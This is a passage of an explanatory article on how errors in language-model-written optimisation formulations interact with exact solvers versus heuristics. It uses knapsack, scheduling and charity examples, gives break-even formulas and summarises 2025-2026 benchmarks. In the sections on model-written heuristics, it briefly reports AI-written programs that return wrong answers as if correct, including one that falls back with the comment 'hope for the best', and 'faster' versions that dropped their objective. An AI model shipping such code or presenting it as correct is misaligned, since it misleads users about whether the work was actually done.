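A short-sighted method can make the same mistake with a complete formula that an exact solver makes when the formula omits a cost. Suppose an employee costs 3 a month in wages, 2.5 to lay off and 1 to rehire, and has no work for one month. Keeping the employee costs 3, while a layoff followed by rehiring costs 3.5. If the formula leaves out the layoff cost, laying off and rehiring appears to cost only 1, so an exact solver lays the employee off. A planner that looks only one month ahead lays the employee off under either formula,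 because even the full layoff cost of 2.5 is less than 3 and the planner ignores the later cost of rehiring.

A term that is counted too many times can mislead every method equally. *OptArgus* gives an example in which the formula adds the storage cost once per product, although the stock variable already covers all products. With three products, a storage cost of 1 per unit becomes 3. If a unit costs 10 now and 12 next month, buying now and storing it costs 11, but the formula gives 13. Any method that compares the two options therefore picks the later purchase, which costs 1 more per unit. In the knapsack, counting A's value twice makes the exact solver pack A as well, so it loses 18, the same as the greedy rule.

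Lian and colleagues' test for missing terms depends on strong optimisation. The test multiplies a cost in the input data by 0.001 and solves the problem again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, the term for that cost is probably missing from the formula. When the knapsack formula includes the penalty of 25, the exact solver packs A for a value of 30. When the penalty falls to 0.025, the solver switches to B and C for about 48, so the term passes the test. When the formula omits the penalty, the value stays at 48 and the test gives a warning. The greedy rule packs A every time, so it would trigger the warning whether or not the formula included the penalty. The test does not detect wrong magnitudes, such as a value of 24 for an item worth 3.

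### Misplaced values and wrong weights

In the original example, C was worth 3 and the language model read it as 24, but the greedy rule still chose A. If the model instead swaps the values of A and C, C gets a value of 30 and A a value of 3. The greedy rule now packs C first and then B, as the exact solver does, and both get 27 instead of 30. The greedy rule no longer avoids the loss because a swap raises one item in the order and lowers another.

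When the weights are wrong, two plans can have similar scores but very different true values. Suppose plan X costs 10,000 and emits 50 tonnes, while plan Y costs 10,100 and emits 5 tonnes. With a weight of 1 on both cost and tonnes, X scores 10,050 and Y scores 10,105, so an exact solver chooses X. If avoiding a tonne is worth 100 to the user, the true costs are 15,000 for X and 10,600 for Y, so the user loses 4,400.

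With a 1% tolerance, the solver could stop at Y, but it could also stop at a plan with slightly higher cost and emissions than X. Asking for several plans with nearly equal scores and comparing their emissions would be more reliable.

### Wrong mathematical form

Suppose a customer needs 20 tonnes, exactly one truckload. A truck costs 400 from the first depot and 410 from the second, but the first has only 15 tonnes in stock. The language model writes a cost formula that charges by the tonne instead of by the truck, at 20 per tonne from the first depot and 20.5 from the second. An exact solver minimizes this formula by taking 15 tonnes from the first depot and 5 from the second, for a calculated cost of 402.5. That plan needs two trucks and actually costs 810, while a single truck from the second depot would have cost 410.

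A greedy rule that starts with the cheapest tonnes produces the same split. An interior-point run stopped early also takes some tonnes from each depot, so its plan includes the cost of both trucks. The barrier pushes the solution toward balanced plans, which helped with diminishing returns but is a disadvantage with fixed costs, where concentrated plans do better.

A heuristic can do better than an exact solver when its rule includes information missing from the formula. *OptArgus* describes scheduling formulas that define a variable for the time at which the last job finishes but never connect it to the jobs. The solver sets the variable to zero, so every schedule scores the same. With jobs of 6, 5, 4 and 3 hours and two machines, it could put all the jobs on one machine and finish after 18 hours. A standard heuristic assigns the jobs from longest to shortest, each to the machine with less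 work so far, and finishes after 9 hours, the best possible time.

The standard rule succeeds because its designers already knew the usual goal, assuming the language model did not also write the rule. A greedy rule using the faulty formula would score the machines equally. But the standard rule would be wrong if this user wanted to keep one machine free for repairs.

### Errors in the constraints

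Constraint errors were about six times as common as objective errors in the expert counts. A weaker method can help with them for a different reason: it may leave some capacity unused. If the knapsack's limit is really 9 but the language model reads 10, the exact solver's choice of B and C is too heavy, while the greedy choice of A still fits. But if the model reads 11 when the limit is 10, both methods pack A and B, which weigh 11. If it reads 9 when the limit is 10, both pack A and miss the better packing.

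An interior-point run stopped early leaves some slack in every inequality constraint. In the relaxed knapsack with C at 24.1 and μ = 1, the plan leaves about 0.21 units of weight unused. It would still fit if the true limit were 9.8, but not if it were 9.5. A user who doubts the weight limit can get a larger margin by lowering that limit before running an exact solver.

The appendix on silent failures in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) traces nearly all the wrong answers from its baseline prompt to the formulation, because the solvers were sound. When the language model's constraints were too loose, the solver could return a plan that broke the real rules, and when they were too tight, the plan was allowed but worse than the best one. A weaker search under the same overly tight constraints cannot find the plans they exclude.

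## When an exact solver makes mistakes in the objective costlier

Someone who plans with a heuristic and is thinking of switching to an exact solver has to weigh what the solver adds when the objective is right against what it costs when the objective is wrong. Let G be the true value that the exact solver gains over the heuristic when the objective is right, L the extra true value it loses when the objective is wrong, and p the probability that the objective is wrong. Switching then changes the true value by (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is positive when

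p < G / (G + L).

In the knapsack, G is 48 − 30 = 18. If C is really worth 3, the exact packing is worth 27 and the greedy one 30, so L is 3 and the threshold is 18/21, or 86%. If C is instead a project that ends in a lawsuit and really costs the user 194, B and C together are worth −170, so L is 200 and the threshold drops to 18/218, or 8%.

The extracted objective is the same in both cases, so G equals the optimality gap and G + L equals the disappointment the heuristic avoids if the objective is wrong. The user can find the gap by running both methods and comparing their scores. The avoided disappointment is harder to estimate because it depends on the true objective.

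Exact solving can also take extra time and effort. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) reports that most formulations from each language model tested took longer to solve than an expert's formulation of the same problem. If we value the extra time and effort at K per decision, the threshold becomes (G − K)/(G + L). With K = 5, the first threshold falls from 86% to 62%.

For some errors L is negative. If A is actually worth 3 instead of 30, the exact packing is worth 45 more than the greedy one, so the exact solver does better with or without this error. In the spanning-tree problem both methods find equally good trees, so G and L are both zero.

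### Several errors, irreversible harm and repeated use

A request can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose the knapsack formula is right 65% of the time. In 20% of cases C is really worth 3, in 10% A is really worth 3, and in 5% C leads to the lawsuit. The exact solver's average advantage is then

0.65 × 18 − 0.20 × 3 + 0.10 × 45 − 0.05 × 200 = 5.6.

If the lawsuit happened in 8% of cases and the formula was right in 62%, the average would be −0.9. The result depends largely on the probability of the rarest error, which is usually the hardest to estimate.

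Even when switching gains on average, it can cause a loss from which the user cannot recover. With L = 200 and p = 5%, switching gains 7.1 per decision on average, or 142 over 20 decisions. But if errors are independent, the chance of at least one lawsuit in those 20 decisions is 64%. A user with only 150 in reserve could go bankrupt before most of the gains arrive.

When the same formula serves many decisions, the threshold depends on how soon the user corrects it. Suppose the formula serves n decisions, a wrong one causes k bad results before the user fixes it, and both methods do equally well after that. Switching then pays when

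p < nG / (nG + kL).

With 20 decisions and L = 200, the threshold is 8% if the user never notices the error, 15% if the user fixes it after 10 bad results, and 64% if the user fixes it after one. The exact solver's mistake is also easier to notice, because the user expects 48 and gets −170. A user of the greedy rule expects 30 and gets 30, and so learns nothing about C.

### Conditions that raise L

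A large space of solutions gives an exact solver more chances to find a combination with a drawback that the objective omits. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studies a simplified school timetable from San Francisco, in which ten schools can each start at one of three times, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules. Suppose the objective omits a drawback that arises only when five particular schools start at particular times. One schedule in 243 has this drawback, so a search of ten random schedules has about a 4% chance of including one. An exact solver returns such a schedule whenever the objective ranks it first.

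A weaker search protects much less against an error in a single coefficient, such as the value of one school starting at 7:50. That coefficient affects a third of all schedules, so a random sample of ten almost always includes at least one affected schedule. Adding schools can also raise G, because the larger space may contain better schedules as well as worse ones.

L is also larger when the objective barely penalizes extreme plans. Suppose a charity divides 100 among ten programmes. Nine return 1.05 per unit of money, and the formula gives the tenth a return of 1.50 when it is really 0.50. An exact solver puts everything into the tenth programme, which returns 50. An even split returns 99.5, so L is 49.5. If no programme may receive more than 20, the exact plan returns 94 and L is only 5.5. The cap also reduces G, the gain if 1.50 is correct, from 40.5 to 4.5. The threshold is 45% with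 or without the cap, so the cap reduces the loss from a mistake without changing which method does better on average.

Errors in the data for rarely used options are more likely to go uncorrected until the solver finds them. A firm knows what its regular supplier charges, but its price for a supplier it has never used may come from an old list. Data tables can also contain markers, such as 0 for "not available", that look like real numbers. In an audit of wrong answers, *Formalize, Don't Optimize* attributes 10% to misread markers. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex treated a fuel cost of 0 as a missing connection, although it meant a free move. The opposite mistake, treating a missing connection as a free move, would be more dangerous with an exact solver. The solver would route lorries along a road that doesn't exist, while a dispatcher who adjusts yesterday's routes might never try it.

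If the user doesn't review a bad plan, they carry it out in full. In the school study, a language model played 436 parents, principals and other stakeholders, each with a hidden score for every schedule. A second model adjusted the formula through a few predefined tools, and an exact solver found the schedule. The tools kept the formula mathematically valid, but it could still miss what the stakeholder wanted. Drossman and colleagues found that 16.7% of the stakeholders had their highest-scoring schedule after one exchange, compared with 65.1% after a conversation. The average score rose from 0.70 to 0.93 of the maximum. Telling the stakeholders to share everything at the start raised the 16.7% only to 26.3%, because many preferences came up only in response to a concrete schedule. Real people may gain less from a review, since the simulated stakeholders could check each schedule against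 their hidden score.

Automatic checks can also lower L. In tests on real errors made by language models, the solution check in *Opt-Verifier* (2026) caught 94% of wrong objectives and 72% of wrong numbers. If a check catches the misreading of C 72% of the time and the user then uses the greedy packing instead, the average L falls from 200 to 56 and the threshold rises from 8% to 24%.

False alarms make checking more expensive. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-flash to judge 5,769 formulations from a smaller model. It rejected 96.5% of the wrong formulations, but also 35.6% of those with the correct optimal value. For their own tests, which use a solver instead of a judge, they calculated that checking every formulation is worthwhile if acting on a wrong one costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a review.

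### Conditions that raise G

An exact solver can improve most on a heuristic where the heuristic often misses the best solution to a correct objective. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) compares greedy rules with a pipeline in which GPT-4o writes an integer program and Gurobi solves it. It covers knapsack problems, graph colouring (splitting people or objects into as few groups as possible while keeping certain pairs apart) and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). The table shows how often each method found an optimal solution.

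| Problem | Greedy rule | GPT-4o and solver, textbook wording | GPT-4o and solver, everyday wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 98.0% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Knapsack | 75.3% | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| Travelling salesman | 30.7% | 86.0% | 48.9% |

G is zero in 98% of the colouring problems, because the greedy rule already finds an optimal solution. In the travelling salesman problem, an exact solver with the correct objective would improve on the greedy route 69% of the time.

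The comparison favours the greedy rules, which received the correct data directly, while GPT-4o had to extract everything from text. Some of the pipeline's failures were crashes or broken constraints rather than wrong objectives. The problems were small, with at most nine cities or 24 items, and GPT-4o is an old model. Duchnowski and colleagues also did not measure how far the suboptimal solutions fell short, so their figures show how often G is positive but not how large it is.

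G tends to be larger when choices have to fit together, as in the knapsack, where choosing A blocks both other items. If the limits are so tight that the heuristic finds no feasible plan, G is the full value of having a plan. G also grows with the budget, since a 1% saving is worth 500 on a budget of 50,000 and 500,000 on a budget of 50 million.

### Heuristics written by language models

The break-even formula assumes that both methods receive the same objective and work as designed. A textbook knapsack rule works as designed, but a language model that writes its own heuristic can introduce new mistakes.

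*Formalize, Don't Optimize* tests this on 100 scheduling, routing, packing and puzzle problems, with 4,577 sets of input data. Three language models each wrote programs in three ways, as a complete search algorithm in Python, as a problem description for the solver OR-Tools through Python, and as a description for the same solver in MiniZinc, a language for describing constraints. The first figure in each cell is the share of all cases with a correct answer, and the second is the share of returned answers that were correct.

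| Approach | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own algorithm | 29.1% / 60.9% | 63.4% / 81.2% | 60.6% / 85.6% |
| Solver through Python | 43.9% / 83.9% | 70.2% / 89.3% | 71.6% / 87.8% |
| Solver through MiniZinc | 30.0% / 88.8% | 52.2% / 92.4% | 54.4% / 92.5% |

All three models solved the most cases when they used Python to state the problem for the solver. The algorithms they wrote themselves were the most likely to return a wrong answer as if it were right. One program, meant to fit squares into a larger square, put them all in the same corner when it reached its search limit. Another, for a chess puzzle, fell back on a simple path with the comment "hope for the best".

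The benchmark accepts only optimal solutions, so it counts a valid but suboptimal heuristic answer as wrong. In a detailed breakdown, such answers made up only 11% to 15% of the wrong answers from the models' own algorithms. Most of the wrong answers contradicted the reference version of the problem.

The researchers also asked the models to make their programs faster. The median speed-up was only 3% to 12%, and some programs became much less accurate. On the anti-magic square, a number puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex removed its program's exhaustive search for small cases and directed the program's random moves towards cells that looked wrong. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

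Asking for faster programs also introduced errors in the objective. In a bus-scheduling problem, the original program minimised the number of shifts. The faster version fixed the number of shifts at a lower bound given in the data, as if that were the minimum, and removed the objective. Accuracy fell from 75% to 8.3% because the bound was usually too low for any valid schedule.

These results show that asking a language model for a heuristic can raise p, so any protection that weaker search provides has to outweigh the additional mistakes. A tested heuristic from a library avoids this problem. The results do not compare strong and weak search on the same flawed objective.

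### Tracing a bad result to the formula

When an exact solver returns a bad plan, the error is almost certainly in the formula or the data, but with a heuristic it may also be in the search. A user who receives A alone from the greedy rule cannot tell whether the language model undervalued B and C or the rule missed them.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* sorted 750 rejected answers from programs that used OR-Tools through Python by the translation error behind them. Most often, in 38% of cases, the model had left out a rule. In another 16%, it had followed a familiar template. For example, two models made a buyer visit every city because the problem resembled the travelling salesman problem, although the buyer could skip some. For algorithms the models wrote themselves, the paper compared failures across approaches to separate translation errors from search errors. It estimated that faulty search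 caused 29% of the wrong answers for Gemini, 51% for DeepSeek and 63% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Exact results are also easier to compare between runs. If an item becomes more valuable and nothing else changes, the best possible total cannot fall, but a greedy total can. Suppose B is worth 26, so the greedy rule packs B and C for a total of 50. If A's value rises from 30 to 32, the rule packs A first and its total falls to 32, while the exact total stays at 50.

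Li and Hai use relationships like this to test formulations without knowing the right answer. They change a number, solve again and check whether the optimal value moves in a direction the text allows. None of 326 correct formulations failed. When they applied Lian and colleagues' test for missing terms and constraints to the same formulations, it wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. That test flags a formulation if changing a number leaves the optimal value the same, but a plentiful resource can shrink a lot without affecting the plan.

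With only the information available in normal use, the tests caught every reversed objective but only 19.9% of omitted objective terms and 38.5% of numbers that were ten times too large. A number that is too large still moves the total in the expected direction, so the tests detect it mainly by swapping all the data of two interchangeable products, which should leave the best total unchanged.

Exactness also ensures that the plan satisfies every constraint in the formula, though not those that the language model left out.

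### Accidental protection

A user might keep a weaker method because it seems to have avoided bad plans so far. A search found no experiments that ran exact and weaker methods on the same objectives generated by language models, so it is unknown how much a weaker method protects the user. That protection can also disappear even if the request and the formula stay the same.

In the earlier example with one bad outlier among 100 options, a search of 10 options was worth 0.885 on average, and a full search was worth −5. If the limit of 10 comes from a time limit, a computer ten times as fast will search all 100 options. The only visible change is a higher extracted score, which looks like an improvement. A better solver can have the same effect.

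A second small mistake can remove the protection too. If the language model misreads C as 24 and B as 26 instead of 24, the greedy rule packs B and C, as the exact solver does.

### Deliberate substitutes

A user can protect against errors in the objective by changing the objective or the constraints, and still solve the problem exactly. The table shows several ways to do this for the charity that divides 100 among ten programmes. The tenth programme's return is 1.50 in the formula, and its true return is either 1.50 or 0.50.

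| Plan | Amount for the tenth programme | Value if 1.50 is right | Value if it is really 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Even split | 10 | 109.5 | 99.5 |
| Robust, for returns from 0.50 to 1.50 | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| Regularised | 50.5 | 127.7 | 77.2 |
| At most 20 moved from a current even split | 30 | 118.5 | 88.5 |
| Smallest share within 10% of the best score | 66.7 | 135 | 68.3 |

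*Robust optimisation* chooses the plan with the best result in the worst case that the user considers possible. This guarantees a minimum result within the range of values the user allows, but the plan depends heavily on that range. In the knapsack, if C could be worth 3 to 24, the method chooses A, because B and C together might be worth only 27. If C could be worth 10 to 24, it chooses B and C, which are then worth at least 34. A user who chooses A because the range is too wide loses 18 whenever C is worth 24.

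When past data are available, robust optimisation can guard against the worst case over a set of probability distributions around the observed one. Liu and colleagues explain in their work on over-optimistic forecasts that a set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence can be larger than necessary. A small set acts roughly like a penalty on variability, so this kind of robust optimisation is also a form of regularisation. A single request to a language model does not provide the past data needed to build such a set.

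The regularised plan in the table maximises the objective minus 0.005 times the sum of the squared amounts. A larger penalty moves the plan towards an even split, and a smaller one moves it towards the exact solution. As with the barrier term, the user has to choose the strength of the penalty, and an even split is not a sensible fallback in every problem.

A limit on change keeps the plan close to one whose results people already know. The objective for the school timetables includes a similar term, the average change in start times, mainly to reduce disruption for families. This term also discourages options nobody has tried. A limit on change does the most harm when current practice is poor, because it blocks the improvements the user needs most. It can't be used for a new project, which has no current practice to stay close to.

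The solver can instead produce several near-optimal plans, and a person chooses among them using knowledge that the formula lacks. In the table's example, this works only if that person suspects the tenth programme. The method also fails if the better plan scores too low to be on the list. The greedy knapsack scores 37.5% below the exact one, so a list of all packings within 10% of the best would not include it.

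As with the relaxed knapsack, an extreme plan is best on average because the objective is linear. The tenth programme should get everything if the misreading is less than 45% likely, and nothing if it is more likely than that. The plans in between reduce the possible loss but don't improve the average result.

Solving a problem under several extracted objectives can help identify which reading is right. Li and Hai had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, formulate each problem eight times and took the most common optimal value. On a set of short word problems, this raised accuracy from 35.1% for a single attempt to 39.3%. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 50.6% of the problems, so a better way of choosing among them could have raised accuracy further.

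Agreement between language models is weak evidence that they are right when they share the same misunderstanding. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, all three models failed on many of the same problems. On one of these, a kidney-exchange problem, each model gave 35 to 37 rejected answers. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies a part of the request that the user can clarify.

### A test before switching

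Before replacing a heuristic with an exact solver, a user can run both on the extracted objective and score the two plans under several plausible readings of the request. The user can produce these readings by repeating the extraction, changing numbers they doubt, and adding costs that the request doesn't mention. Scoring the finished plans takes only arithmetic, even when finding them took hours.

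A plan the user has already carried out is a good test of the objective. Gurobi's *Testing*, a guide to checking formulations from language models, recommends entering a known feasible solution and comparing its calculated value with the value the user observed. If the user packed B and C last month and they were worth 27, a calculated value of 48 reveals an error. When a result looks wrong, the guide suggests rewriting the request instead of patching the formula, because the language model has usually misinterpreted the problem as a whole.

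The user should score the plans directly instead of comparing the optimal values of different formulations. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) points out that two correct formulations can have different optimal values but the same optimal solutions. Conversely, when Li and Hai added a single error to correct formulations, 23.8% of the faulty versions still had the correct optimal value.

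For the knapsack, the test could look like this:

| Reading of the request | Exact plan (B and C) | Greedy plan (A) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 48 | 30 | +18 |
| C is worth 3 | 27 | 30 | −3 |
| A is worth 3 | 48 | 3 | +45 |
| B and C together incur a penalty of 25 | 23 | 30 | −7 |
| C ends in a lawsuit and costs 194 | −170 | 30 | −200 |

If the user gives these readings probabilities of 80%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 2%, in that order, the exact plan is worth 11.9 more on average. It remains better on average until the probability of a lawsuit rises to about 7.5%, with the increase taken from the probability of the first reading.

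The test cannot detect an error that is missing from the list, but it can show which question matters most. Here, the user should find out whether C could lead to a lawsuit before spending time on whether it is worth 3 or 24.
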